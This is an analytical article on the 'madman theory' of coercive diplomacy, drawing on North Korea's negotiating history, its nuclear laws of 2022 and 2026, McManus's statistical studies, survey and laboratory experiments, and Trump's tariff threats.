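| **Six-party deals, 2005–07** | Fuel and aid worth 1 million tons of oil, removal from the terrorism list, talks on normal relations | About three-quarters of the fuel and aid; removal from the list until Trump restored it in 2017 | A shutdown of almost two years, with part of the plant disabled |
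| **Singapore, 2018** | New relations, a lasting peace, security guarantees | Three meetings with a president; smaller military exercises | A pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests, and some soldiers' remains |

North Korea never received the reactors promised in the 1994 Agreed Framework, a peace treaty or normal relations with Washington, any of which would have changed its position permanently. What it did receive, such as oil shipments, could be stopped at short notice, and most of what it gave was just as temporary. Both sides made sure they could back out because neither trusted the other to go first, which limited how much either could gain.

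The concessions also shrank as the arsenal grew. In 1994 North Korea had enough plutonium for perhaps one or two bombs, and it was promised two power stations. In 2018 it had dozens of bombs, and it got the cancellation of a military exercise. But it kept the bombs, which it may have valued more than anything on offer. *Method to the madness of Chairman Kim* notes that neither rewards nor punishments had stopped the program since the first crisis. If the main purpose of the crises was to gain time for building weapons, they worked even though the concessions shrank.

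### Was it madness?

Many people have thought that North Korea's leaders were mad, or at least wanted to seem so. McManus told the journalist Abhinav Chakraborty in 2026 that Kim Jong Un had probably developed a stronger reputation for madness than Nixon, George W. Bush or Vladimir Putin. She mentioned his extreme threats and the killings of his uncle and his brother. In 2017, according to PBS's *Kim Jong Un is dangerous and unpredictable but not a madman*, some foreign officials thought him irrational, while others suspected him of copying Nixon. Simon's *Kim Jong-un and the “Madman Theory” of Diplomacy* treats Kim's conduct as a bluff that occasional small attacks on South Korea keep believable.

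Kim Jong Un had the strongest reputation as a madman of the three Kims but won the fewest concessions, which is a reason to doubt that the reputation helped. The comparison is rough, because the Americans also wanted more from him than from his grandfather. The Agreed Framework is a better reason for doubt. It was a schedule of small exchanges in which each side could stop if the other did, and North Korea would not get the key parts of the reactors until inspectors had accounted for its plutonium. Such an agreement makes sense only with someone who can weigh consequences, so Clinton's negotiators must have believed that Pyongyang would respond to incentives and would refrain from war if it got what it had been promised.

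Specialists mostly see North Korea's brinkmanship as calculated. Denny Roy, a political scientist, took up the question in *North Korea and the "Madman" theory* (1994). In a later article, he lists simple irrationality among the explanations for North Korea's behavior but finds it more plausible that provocations are meant to deter stronger enemies and to increase Pyongyang's leverage when it demands payments. Michishita, in *North Korea's Military Diplomatic Campaigns, 1966-2008*, argues that four decades of military adventures amount to a "consistent, calculated use of military tools". He draws on interviews with defectors and on archives from both sides of the Cold War. He thinks the campaigns became more intense while their aims became more modest, and that by the end the regime wanted mainly to survive, to have normal relations with the United States and Japan, and to get economic aid.

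Some of the best evidence comes from the aftermath of the EC-121 attack. In *On the Brink*, Jackson quotes what North Korea's foreign minister, Pak Seong-Cheol, privately told a worried Soviet ambassador. Pak said that if North Korea did nothing when a plane intruded, two would come the next day, then four or five, and the danger of war would grow, whereas a "firm rebuff" would reduce it. His deputy complained that the Americans had not learned the proper lesson from the *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship that North Korea captured the year before. Jackson, who worked on Korea policy in Obama's Pentagon, concludes that North Korea's leaders are not suicidal and believe that small acts of violence build a reputation that prevents a large war.

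Pak was speaking to a patron who had asked him to justify himself, so he had some reason to make a reckless act sound prudent. But the same reasoning appears thirty-three years later, in 2002, when Kang Sok Ju, the North's chief negotiator, told the American envoy James Kelly that if North Korea disarmed under pressure it would be "beaten to death" like Yugoslavia or the Taliban. Jackson also cites a study of the years 1997 to 2006 which found that North Korean rhetoric became more vitriolic when the United States acted aggressively toward other countries, as it did in Iraq in 2003. A frightened government might have kept quiet instead. But Jackson goes too far in calling these beliefs about reputation the only plausible explanation for the attacks. Roy's abstract mentions another, that Kim Jong Il needed a constant state of near-war to keep support at home.

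Pak described a reputation for resolve, which is easy to confuse with a reputation for madness. The difference is that opponents know what will provoke a resolute government and can avoid doing it, but they don't know what will provoke an unpredictable one. Still, the two reputations overlap in Ellsberg's scheme, because he counted abnormal preferences as a kind of apparent madness, and Jackson thinks North Koreans would rather accept a war than be seen to give in on a matter they consider existential. Choy (2010), in *Explaining North Korean Foreign Policy*, suggests another way the regime could be reckless without being mad. He draws on prospect theory, the psychological finding that people take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and proposes that the regime sees itself as facing losses when its survival is in danger. Either way, the extreme behavior is tied to one issue,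 the regime's survival, which makes it closer to the situational kind that McManus expects to be useful, and few foreigners would call a dictator mad for fighting for his life.

The third explanation is North Korea's artillery, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the Kims' minds. Seoul is about 50 kilometers from the border, within range of a great many North Korean guns. Jackson writes that they could destroy most of the city within hours. That is a high estimate, but a tenth of that damage would still be a catastrophe. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, the first American interest in Korea is that these guns are never fired in combat.

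Suppose that the Agreed Framework would have cost about $5 billion in reactors and oil, and that a war in 1994 would have cost $500 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration. The deal was worth making if it lowered the chance of war by more than one percentage point. American planners were studying an air strike and North Korea was promising to answer sanctions with war, so the deal almost certainly lowered the chance by more than that. It also kept North Korea from producing new plutonium for eight years. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors, which made the deal even cheaper for Washington. A sane and well-informed American president could therefore have signed it.

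But North Korea had the artillery in 1985 and 2015 too, and nobody made concessions to keep it from firing. The artillery explains why Clinton did not bomb Yongbyon, but not why he agreed in 1994 to build reactors for North Korea. That agreement depended on North Korea having a new nuclear program to bargain with and being willing to risk war until he accepted a deal. Artillery and deliberate risk-taking account for nearly everything in the first two episodes. A belief that the Kims were mad may have made American officials a little more anxious, but it's hard to find a concession that they would have refused to a sane government with the same artillery and reactor.

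### The 2022 law on automatic retaliation

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law on when and how it would use nuclear weapons. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) highlights a new clause under which, if an attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. South Korea and the United States have rehearsed plans to kill Kim Jong Un at the start of a war, and the clause is a response to them.

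Those plans exploited a weakness in his deterrent. Only Kim could order a nuclear strike, so an enemy who killed him quickly might face no retaliation. His surviving generals would have had to decide whether to fire, knowing that the response would destroy them. The clause is meant to take that decision away from them by making retaliation automatic. Suppose the allies had thought that a strike on Kim carried a 20% chance of nuclear retaliation. If they believed retaliation was automatic, they would have to raise that estimate to nearly 100%, while the risk of leaving him alone would not change.

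A leader with a reputation for madness struggles to create that gap between the two risks. The clause allows for the possibility that a sane man in the bunker might hesitate, and is meant to make his hesitation irrelevant, as a driver in a game of chicken does when he throws away his steering wheel. It therefore doesn't require anyone to think that Kim is enraged or indifferent to death.

Nobody outside North Korea can see whether an automatic system exists, though, whereas the other driver can see the wheel go out of the window. Lee Sangkyu, a South Korean defense analyst, thinks in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law* that North Korea will try in the long term to build something like Russia's Perimeter, which sends firing orders to surviving missiles if an attack disables the leadership. He thinks it goes too far to read the clause as giving anyone else the authority to launch. Newer evidence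 counts against him, because a revised constitution adopted in March 2026 says that Kim may delegate the use of nuclear forces to the state's nuclear command organization. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) says this was the first time North Korea had mentioned delegation. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, connects the change with the American seizure of Venezuela's president and the Israeli attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, both earlier in 2026.

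Kim has a strong reason to announce such an arrangement without putting it into effect, because it would require him to trust his officers every day with the power to fire nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War is unsure that he would do so in practice, so he may only be pretending to have given up control. If he really has given it up, an officer could launch a nuclear strike by mistake. Lee notes that North Korea's early warning system is weak, and an officer who loses contact with Pyongyang during a conventional battle might conclude that the leadership is under attack. The law's other conditions are even looser, allowing a nuclear strike if an attack on important targets is "judged to be on the horizon", and for "taking the initiative in war".

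Kim also used the law to bind himself not to bargain over his nuclear weapons. DW's *N. Korea threatens nuclear strikes if 'provoked'* (2022) reports that he told parliament the law drew "an irretrievable line" so that there could be no such bargaining. This commitment is weaker than the first because, as Davenport observes, a largely symbolic legislature won't stop him from changing the policy. He would lose some face, but his control of the newspapers would limit the damage.

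### Relations in late 2026

He has kept to that position so far. In a speech in February 2026 he said that the two countries could coexist peacefully if the United States accepted his nuclear program, and he warned of "eternal confrontation" if it did not. The revised constitution removes the old commitment to reunification and treats South Korea as a separate country. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that it appeared online on 11 November. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that the country had about 60 to 100 nuclear weapons in July and could produce 7 to 18 more each year.

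Trump has spent much of his second term, which began in 2025, asking to meet Kim. In August 2026 he said Kim had responded and they would meet by the end of the year. In October, five people with knowledge of the matter said Washington had received no reply, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korean officials see little chance of Trump-Kim meeting in 2026* (2026). The United States had scaled back its exercises with South Korea, but the analyst Ankit Panda thought Kim wanted a public signal that required a greater sacrifice. In November Trump attended summits in Asia and left without meeting Kim. The Standard's *Why Kim didn't meet Trump, despite the hype* (2026) recounts that North Korean media showed Kim at a ski resort, on a sacred mountain and at a naval university.

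Lim Eul-chul, one of the experts in that account, thinks Kim concluded after Hanoi that he and Trump might understand each other but that the United States cannot be trusted, whoever governs it. Kim also needs Washington less than his father did. Russia gives him economic and military support in return for help in its war against Ukraine, his trade with China is growing, and his hackers steal cryptocurrency. His bigger arsenal protects him from attack but does not force the Americans to make concessions. This fits the argument by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann that nuclear weapons are much better at deterring than at compelling.

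Kim Jong Un may yet get a better offer than his father or grandfather did. According to *Kim Jong Un ignores Trump's ‘outreach’* (2026), a summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, the Trump administration has considered formally ending the Korean War and negotiating limits on tests without explicitly demanding that North Korea dismantle its weapons. In *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea* (O'Connor, 2026), Victor Cha, a former American official, suggests that Trump wants such a deal for his legacy and a Nobel Peace Prize. The *Journal* also reported that American officials waited outside North Korea's UN mission in Manhattan to hand a letter from Trump to a passing diplomat. The diplomat later put it down, unopened, in front of an American representative at a UN meeting.

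## What statistics and experiments show

North Korea had artillery, plutonium and frightening leaders all at once, so its history can't show how much the leaders' reputation mattered by itself. Statistics can help by comparing many leaders and allowing for differences in their countries' power. McManus did this for the years 1986 to 2010 in *Crazy Like a Fox?* (online 2019, print 2021). She found that countries started disputes with supposed madmen far more often than with other leaders. When supposed madmen started the disputes, their opponents were more likely to resist. The first result is fairly solid, but the second depends on a handful of cases.

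### Counting the word "crazy"

Nobody has a complete record of what governments privately think of each foreign leader, so McManus counted how often newspapers used certain words about them. Her *Online Appendix to "Crazy like a Fox?"* describes how research assistants searched the English-language world press for "leader", "president" or "prime minister" within five words of "crazy", "insane", "irrational" or one of several other adjectives. They read each result and kept those that described a country's current leader, or that leader's government or policies. They left out denials, comments on the tone of a speech, and anything leaders said about themselves. The madness score uses "crazy", "insane" and "irrational".

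A raw count would make American presidents look madder than almost anyone, because newspapers write about them so much. McManus therefore divided each leader's count by the number of articles she would expect about a typical leader of a similar country. Leading the United States added about 45,000 articles a year to that estimate. Dividing by the actual number of articles would have hidden part of the reputation she wanted to measure, because leaders who seem mad attract extra coverage.

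Leaders with the highest scores count as having a strong reputation for madness, those with lower scores above zero a slight one, and the rest none.

This measure is crude. A journalist who calls a leader insane may mean that he has a bad temper, that he has strange aims, or only that the journalist dislikes him. One of the appendix's examples is a *Toronto Star* columnist's 2006 statement that North Korea and Iran both had leaders she "would generously call insane". *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, a doctoral dissertation (Campbell-Seremetis 2020), objects that such counts can't separate press rhetoric from what decision-makers believe. Even decision-makers may disagree with each other, as British officials did about Khrushchev.

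### How leaders come to seem mad

McManus also found that the two best predictors of a strong reputation for madness were starting many military disputes in recent years and being in office for a long time. Age, education, military service, a past as a rebel and ruling as a personal dictator made no clear difference. Leaders of democracies were more likely than others to have slight reputations for madness, perhaps because journalists can safely insult them. No woman in the data had a strong reputation.

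In Lawfare, Seitz and Talmadge argue that it is hard to persuade anyone that a leader is truly mad, and that reputations usually form early in a leader's time in office. A leader whom foreigners have considered sensible for five years may therefore be unable to change their minds by trying the madman strategy. This argument and McManus's finding about long-serving leaders could both be right, though they seem to conflict. If a few dictators got their reputations early and then ruled for decades, most of the years in which a leader had a strong reputation would come late in a long reign.

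A leader's conduct at home can also give him a reputation abroad. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, which McManus wrote with Michael Goldfien and Michael Joseph, gives the example of a leader facing mass protests like those of the Arab Spring. He is too busy trying to stay in power to think about how his response will look in a future crisis with another country, so foreigners can treat it as good evidence of what he is like. The effect should be strongest when the decision at home involves costs like those of an international crisis and is important enough to take up all his attention. The three tested the idea with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge leaders whose characteristics vary at random, and found that domestic choices do affect international reputations.

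This makes the strategy harder for a sane leader. Foreigners learn more from the shooting of protesters or the execution of relatives than from an outburst at a summit, but a leader who does such things to look dangerous is no longer just pretending.

### Supposed madmen as targets

To test whether a reputation for madness deters disputes, McManus examined 62,384 cases in which one country could have started a militarized dispute with another in a given year. A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force, from sending a ship into contested waters to bombing a city. One began in about 0.7% of the cases. After McManus allowed for military power, distance, democracy and recent disputes, leaders with strong reputations for madness were targets nearly six times as often as leaders with none. Leaders with slight reputations were targets about 1.4 times as often.

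These numbers show that governments threatened the supposed madmen more than anyone else, which counts against Schelling's idea that seeming out of control makes a person hard to threaten.

The result holds if McManus leaves out American newspapers or drops English-speaking Western countries from the data. It gets noticeably smaller, but does not disappear, if she compares only pairs of countries that had a dispute in the previous 15 years. The drop suggests that supposed madmen are frequent targets partly because they have more enemies to begin with.

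A few leaders have a lot of influence on the result, though. Saddam Hussein is on one side of 12 of the 20 cases that affect it most, according to McManus's corrected tables. The data treat each pair of countries separately, so in 1991 alone he appears opposite the leaders of Japan, Germany, Qatar and Bahrain. No single case changes the result much, but these cases are not independent of one another.

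It's also hard to tell which came first, the reputation or the hostility. Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, called Saddam "this crazy man" in February 1991, during the Gulf War. A week after North Korea's first nuclear test, Australia's prime minister, John Howard, said the country had an irrational leader. Politicians often call an enemy mad because they are already in conflict with him or want support for attacking him. To guard against this, McManus used each leader's reputation from the year before, controlled for disputes he had recently started, and checked the results with quotations left out. These precautions are sensible, but a feud like the one between the United States and Iraq lasted more than a decade and produced both insults and attacks throughout. The result is therefore good evidence that a reputation for madness does not keep a leader safe, but weaker evidence that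 it provokes attacks.

### Supposed madmen making threats

The madman theory is mainly about compellence, so disputes that the supposed madman starts test it more directly. McManus examined 759 disputes and checked whether the target reciprocated with a threat, display or use of force of its own. Targets did so in 42% of all the disputes. When the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness, they were about 40% more likely to reciprocate, a rate close to 60%.

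Such leaders initiated only 1.9% of the disputes, or about 14. With so few cases, small changes in the analysis can make a large difference to the results, as the table shows.

| Change to the analysis | Are supposed madmen targets more often? | Do their own threats meet more resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Leave out the highest madness scores | Yes | No clear effect |
| Count the top 20% of scores as strong | Yes | No clear effect |
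| Leave out words that appear in quotations | Yes | No clear effect |
| Average each reputation over five years | Yes | No clear effect |
| Use only newspapers from outside the United States | Yes | Probably |
| Drop English-speaking Western countries | Yes | Yes |

For the second row of the right-hand column, McManus removed only the top 1% of scores, which excluded six disputes. The effect also disappeared when she kept only disputes in which the initiator wanted to change the status quo. This is a serious problem because those disputes are the closest to what Nixon had in mind. The evidence doesn't show that strong reputations help in such disputes, or firmly show that they hurt.

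McManus also found that when someone else started the dispute, leaders with strong reputations for madness hit back roughly half as often as other leaders. This restraint doesn't fit their reputations. Many of them faced the United States or a coalition, and McManus's controls for military power may not fully capture how outmatched they were. Still, the result suggests that a leader who seems mad to journalists can recognize when he would lose.

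### A coding error about military power

McManus expected a reputation for madness to harm powerful leaders more than weak ones, because a powerful leader's promise of restraint is harder to believe. She tested this by measuring how the reputation's effect changed with the leader's share of the two countries' combined military capabilities.

She had miscoded that share, and she published a correction in August 2020. Most of her conclusions stayed the same, but this part changed a great deal. In the corrected results, a slight reputation for madness reduces resistance when the leader's country holds less than about 40% of the pair's capabilities, and makes no clear difference when it holds more. A strong reputation becomes more harmful as the leader's country gets more powerful.

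The corrected version fits McManus's argument about assurance better, at least for leaders who make threats. For leaders trying to avoid becoming targets, the pattern reverses, and the reputation harms weaker countries more. McManus calls the support for her hypothesis mixed. She suggests that countries already in a dispute may worry more about broken promises than other countries do.

McManus's data therefore support the madman theory most strongly for a small country whose leader seems slightly unhinged. This makes some sense, since the target can give such a country something without fearing that it will take everything. But about 89 of the 759 disputes had an initiator with a slight reputation for madness, and only some of those initiators were the weaker side. McManus also tested several combinations of reputation and power, so one helpful combination could be partly luck. American presidents,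 who lead the most powerful country in the data, should not expect the same benefit.

### An earlier result with the opposite sign

An earlier version of the project had different results. *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a "Madman" advantage* (McManus, Gerard and colleagues, 2017) reported that targets reciprocated in 57% of disputes started by "sane" leaders but only 43% of those started by "really mad" ones. This seems to support the madman theory, since the targets of "really mad" leaders were less likely to fight back.

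Their analysis covered 1986 to 2005, added "unpredictable" and "erratic" to the list of adjectives, and counted the top 20% of leaders as mad. Any of these differences could have helped to reverse the result. "Unpredictable" is milder than "insane," so the extra words probably brought in leaders who were merely moody. McManus's later study also finds no clear effect when the cutoff is the top 20%. Two versions of the same project shouldn't give opposite results if the effect is real and large, so it's probably small, or at least too small to detect in a few dozen disputes.

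The 2017 analysis also measured whether the leaders who started disputes won them, meaning that the status quo changed in their favor or the other side clearly yielded. The really mad leaders were about two-thirds less likely than others to win the disputes they started. So their targets fought back less often but also gave in less often, which is possible because a government can ignore a threat. If a leader demands a province and the target does nothing, the target hasn't reciprocated, but the leader hasn't got the province.

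This is a weakness of measuring success by reciprocation, in either version. Madman strategists want concessions, not just a lack of resistance. The result on winning is more relevant, and it counts against the theory.

### Nuclear threats and nonaggression pacts

In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons make compellent threats more effective, using a list of more than 200 such threats that governments made between 1918 and 2001. Threats by nuclear powers succeeded about 20% of the time and threats by other states about 32%. After allowing for other differences, they found that having nuclear weapons did not make a threat more likely to succeed.

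Sechser and Fuhrmann give two reasons. Nuclear weapons are not much use for seizing disputed territory, and using them would harm the attacker too much for the threat to be believable over most demands. The madman strategy is supposed to make such threats believable. An average across 200 threats can't show whether it does, because few of the leaders involved had a reputation for madness. But Sechser and Fuhrmann also studied individual crises in which leaders made nuclear threats, including Khrushchev's over Berlin and Nixon's over Vietnam, and they judged both threats to be failures.

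The comparison is limited because governments choose when to make threats. A nuclear power may get its way in easy cases without threatening anybody, which would leave the hard cases on the list. Even so, if nuclear weapons gave their owners a large advantage in compellence, some of it should be visible in 80 years of threats.

Researchers have also used McManus's scores to study nonaggression pacts, in which two countries promise not to attack each other. Leaders with strong reputations for madness were more likely to sign them, while leaders with moderate reputations were not. The effect was weaker when the other country was far away or had more military allies. Frightened neighbors apparently want a promise of restraint, as the argument about assurance suggests, and an isolated leader may want the pact too. It's less clear that these pacts make the neighbors much safer. Saudi Arabia signed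 one with Saddam in 1989, and the following year he invaded Kuwait, which borders Saudi Arabia.

A pact of this kind is a mild success for the feared leader because it makes a coalition against him less likely. But he makes a promise in return, so the pact is not the one-sided concession that Nixon hoped for.

### Survey experiments and the costs at home

An experiment avoids many of the problems with real disputes. A researcher can describe the same crisis to everyone, present the foreign leader as mad to a random half and as sane to the rest, and compare their answers. If the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the description of the leader must be the cause, because the crisis, the weapons and the history were the same.

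In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found more support for the madman theory than most earlier researchers had. Perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. But it also did the leader significant harm at home, which Schwartz thinks could reduce the advantages abroad.

Schwartz explained the drawbacks two years later in Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*. His surveys of the American public suggest that people disapprove of a leader who seems mad, he thinks because they want competent leaders. Nixon expressed a similar view in a 1973 Oval Office conversation, saying "We are never going to have a madman as president" because the American system throws such people out. Schwartz considers this a key reason Nixon hid his own madman strategy from the public.

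Disapproval at home makes a leader's threats less credible abroad. Suppose a target will give in if it puts the chance of war above 10%. Because the leader has a reputation for madness, the target thinks there is a 15% chance that he will want a war, up from 5%. That would be enough to make it give in if nobody could stop him. But the reputation has also alarmed his voters and officials, and the target thinks there is a 50% chance that they will stop him. It therefore puts the chance of war at only 7.5% and refuses.

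Domestic opposition weakens a threat more when the leader needs support for longer. A war or an embargo can last for months, which gives voters and legislators time to object. An American president can order a nuclear strike in minutes, so they could punish him only afterwards, and a leader who doesn't care about losing cities probably wouldn't care much about losing public support. Seeming unstable also does less domestic harm to dictators such as Saddam Hussein and the Kims, who had little reason to worry about losing an election.

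Campbell-Seremetis disagrees with Schwartz. He argues that leaders who seem irrational are more likely to face threats or force and to do badly in negotiations, the reverse of what Schelling's reasoning implies. He too uses survey experiments, one about a hypothetical crisis and another about the nuclear standoff between the United States and North Korea. He also compares how American officials dealt with China, which they considered irrational, and the Soviet Union, which they considered reasonable, during the Korean War.

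Part of his complaint is that researchers treat "mad" as a single thing. His dissertation distinguishes leaders who seem biased, incompetent or irrational, and these impressions could have different effects. Opponents may expect to beat a leader easily if he seems incompetent, but prefer to avoid a fight if he seems not to mind losing half his army. An experiment that only tells people a leader is "crazy" leaves them to decide which of these it means, so two careful researchers could easily get different results.

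### Anger and mood swings in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested something close to the madman strategy in ordinary bargaining. In *Expressing Anger in Conflict*, Van Kleef and Côté (2007) studied when anger gets concessions. People in a weak bargaining position tended to concede more to an angry opponent, whether or not the anger was appropriate. People in a strong position responded to anger that seemed out of place by making tougher demands.

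*The Advantages of Being Unpredictable* (Sinaceur et al., 2013) compared steady anger with changing moods. In the first experiment, pairs of people negotiated face to face, and one of each pair either stayed angry or switched between anger and happiness. In the second, participants received angry and happy messages from a simulated opponent. The third used a written scenario about a negotiator who alternated between anger and disappointment. In all three, people made larger concessions to the inconsistent negotiator than to the consistent one. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less control over the outcome.

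This is the clearest experimental support for Ellsberg's idea that unpredictability can be an advantage. It also shows how unpredictability might work on someone who isn't calculating probabilities, since a person who feels he is losing control may make a concession just to end the negotiation.

There are good reasons to doubt that the same thing happens between governments in a crisis. A participant in an experiment who gives in to an angry stranger doesn't have to worry that the stranger will use the concession to attack him next year, so the problem of assurance hardly arises. He also can't strike first. If he feels he is losing control, he can only concede or hold out, but a government that feels the same might mobilize its army.

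The stakes are also higher in international politics. Someone who concedes a little in a negotiation exercise loses a few points or a little money, whereas conceding a province can end a political career. Participants also react directly to an angry face or message, while a foreign government usually gets its impression of a leader through ambassadors and intelligence reports. Its officials have time to discuss whether he is acting, as the Americans did with Khrushchev.

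Van Kleef and Côté's result about power is probably the most useful one for international politics. It suggests that the same outburst could frighten a weak country and annoy a strong one. Nixon was trying to frighten the Soviet Union, one of the strongest targets he could have chosen. McManus's corrected results don't fit this pattern neatly, since they show a benefit for leaders weaker than their targets. But the leaders she studied had only slight reputations for madness, and newspapers may call a leader crazy even if he has never had an angry outburst.

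### Why the methods disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how disputes get into the data. If a leader is so frightening that many countries give him what he wants before he threatens them, those successes never appear as disputes. Suppose two leaders each want something from 100 countries. With the ordinary leader, 20 countries quietly give in and 80 end up in disputes, of which 34 resist by force. With the madman, 60 quietly give in and 40 end up in disputes, of which 24 resist by force. The madman does worse in the dispute data, because he meets resistance in 60% of his disputes, compared with about 43% for the ordinary leader. But fewer countries resist him overall, 24 compared with 34.

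McManus tried to correct for this with a model that jointly estimates which pairs of countries get into disputes and what happens in those disputes. The harmful effect of a strong reputation remained, and she found no sign that selection was distorting her results. This is only partly reassuring, because the model has no information about countries that gave in quietly, and nobody has a list of them. If such concessions were common, though, historians should have found more of them by now in the records of the governments that made them.

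The dispute data also mix a leader's reputation for madness with his actual judgment, which experiments keep separate. A leader whom newspapers call insane may really be impulsive or badly informed, and he may lose disputes because he picks fights he can't win. McManus and her colleagues on the 2017 study raised this possibility. In the later study, she dropped 52 disputes that looked like strategic blunders, and the resistance to supposed madmen stayed about the same. That is some evidence against this explanation, but poor judgment can affect a dispute without causing an obvious blunder.

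This may be less discouraging for a sane leader who plans to feign madness, since he would have the reputation without the bad judgment. The experiments come closer to his situation, but their respondents simply read that a leader is mad. They have no reason to suspect an act, whereas a foreign intelligence service has every reason to. The limited advantages Schwartz found are therefore probably an upper estimate of what a pretender could expect, at least from opponents who resemble his respondents.

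Survey respondents may not be much like the officials whom a madman strategy is meant to influence. Most have never had to decide whether to concede territory, and they answer alone in a few minutes, without advisers, allies or a next crisis to think about. Chamberlain had all of these, and he spent weeks asking what Hitler would want after the Sudetenland. If officials think harder than the public about later demands, surveys will overstate how well the madman strategy works.

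Members of the public are the right people to ask whether seeming mad hurts a leader at home, because it is their approval the leader stands to lose. Schwartz's evidence that Americans dislike a leader who seems mad is therefore easier to trust than his evidence that such a leader gains something abroad.

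## What happens when extreme threats are repeated and withdrawn

Unlike survey respondents, who judge an imaginary leader once, governments watch a real leader for years and see what he does when someone refuses his demands. Each time he backs down, they have a little more evidence that he is sane.

How much a withdrawn threat hurts a leader's credibility depends on the kind of madness other governments suspect. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that he has extreme preferences and would carry out 95% of his threats if targets refused. If he is sane, he would carry out none. His first threat is therefore 28.5% credible. If the target refuses and he does nothing, the suspicion falls to about 2% by Bayes' rule, and few targets need to worry about his next threat. Now suppose they instead think there is a 30% chance that he is unpredictable and would carry out 5% of his threats. His credibility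 starts at only 1.5%, but it hardly falls when he backs down, because an unpredictable leader usually does back down. After ten withdrawn threats, his credibility is still about 1%.

A leader who seems indifferent to disaster can thus lose that reputation with a single bluff, while one who seems unpredictable can bluff many times and still worry a target that fears a very large loss. Real retreats are also less clear, because a leader who gets a small concession can claim victory, and other governments may disagree about whether he won.

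A leader whose threats are losing their effect may be tempted to threaten something worse. Defense News' commentary *Trump’s madman diplomacy isn’t working on Iran* (2026) argues that this makes the problem worse, because credibility falls as threats become more frequent or more outlandish. The leader could instead carry out a threat. In *It's a Mad, Mad, Mad, Mad, Mad Semi-Vacation*, the political scientist Daniel Drezner repeats his warning from the start of Donald Trump's second term that if Trump can't convince anyone he is mad, he can prove it only by carrying out his most outlandish threats. A leader may also take extreme action without having planned to. In Alter and Zelizer's *Then and Now*, the historian Julian Zelizer points out that nobody fully controls a war, and that its logic can lead to devastating acts like Nixon's bombing of Hanoi in December 1972.

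Announcing the strategy weakens it too. Nixon told only his closest aides, but Trump said publicly as a candidate in 2016, "We have to be unpredictable", and a year later the press reported that he wanted his staff to portray him as a "crazy guy". Once a target knows that a sane leader has decided to act mad, it learns very little from his next outburst. It may still learn something from what he did before he had a reason to pretend. This helps Trump somewhat, because he held extreme views on many issues long before he entered politics.

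### Three reasons for failure

Seitz and Talmadge argued in their 2020 article that madman tactics rarely, if ever, succeed. They looked at Khrushchev, Nixon, Saddam Hussein, Qaddafi and Trump, and found three recurring problems. The target may miss or misread the signal, understand it but not believe it, or believe the threat but doubt that giving in would make it safer.

Nixon's secret alert of 1969 is Seitz and Talmadge's main example of a signal that failed. He chose forces that the American public and his allies would not notice, which also made the alert hard for Moscow to interpret. The National Security Archive found no sign in Soviet memoirs that anyone knew of it. But Seitz and Talmadge cite later interviews in which Soviet policymakers recalled that some American forces had changed their status, though they had no idea why. If these recollections are right, Moscow noticed the alert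 but did not connect it to Vietnam.

Khrushchev had similar trouble. At the start of the Berlin crisis in 1958, he moved medium-range missiles to bases near the city, but American intelligence largely missed them. He tried again in 1961 with President Kennedy, who recalled warning him in Vienna that a nuclear war could kill seventy million people within minutes. Khrushchev, Kennedy said, "just looked at me as if to say, 'So what?'" When this only made Kennedy more determined, Khrushchev ordered the largest nuclear bomb ever built. By the time Soviet scientists tested it in late October, he had settled for walling off West Berlin.

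Kennedy did not believe that Khrushchev would deliberately start a war that would devastate the Soviet Union. One Soviet official said that Nixon "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly" with alerts and leaks, and that his threats had lost credibility as a result. Allies can also make a threat less believable. In late 1950 President Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out nuclear weapons in Korea. Four days later the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, was in Washington to talk him out of using them, and Truman eventually promised to consult the British before any nuclear strike.

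Seitz and Talmadge see all three problems in Trump's first-term policy toward Iran. Iran's government could not tell whether he wanted it to support fewer militias abroad, stop supporting them, or lose power. He ordered a strike after Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019 and then canceled it at the last minute, but in January 2020 he had the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani killed. He had also already abandoned a nuclear agreement that Iran was keeping, so Iran had little reason to think he would keep a new one.

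The three explanations are useful for sorting failures but less convincing as proof that the strategy always fails, because a historian can find one to fit almost any threat that didn't work. Seitz and Talmadge also leave out Hitler's threats over the Sudetenland, McManus's best example of apparent madness winning a concession.

### Trump's tariffs

In April 2025 Trump announced very high tariffs on most of the world. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said publicly, "In game theory, it's called strategic uncertainty," meaning that the other side should not know where the Americans would end up. In *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, Seitz and Talmadge (2025) predicted that the approach would fail in trade for the same reasons as before.

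Trump was more willing than earlier presidents to risk economic harm, but he clearly cared about it. He withdrew his most extreme tariffs after markets fell that April, and he later admitted that the trade war with China was unsustainable at its current level. Traders began to joke that "Trump Always Chickens Out", or TACO. Seitz and Talmadge concluded that he was getting a reputation as a reckless president who still cared about costs.

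Canada had trouble working out what Trump wanted, because he variously criticized its defense spending, its efforts against fentanyl smuggling and its trade practices. Canada also had reason to doubt that any concession would last. It had agreed to renegotiate the North American trade agreement in his first term, and now he was reopening the agreement he had negotiated.

Britain did make concessions. Seitz and Talmadge attribute them to the size of the American economy, not to Trump's behavior. That is plausible but hard to prove, because every country that dealt with an erratic Trump was also dealing with the world's largest economy.

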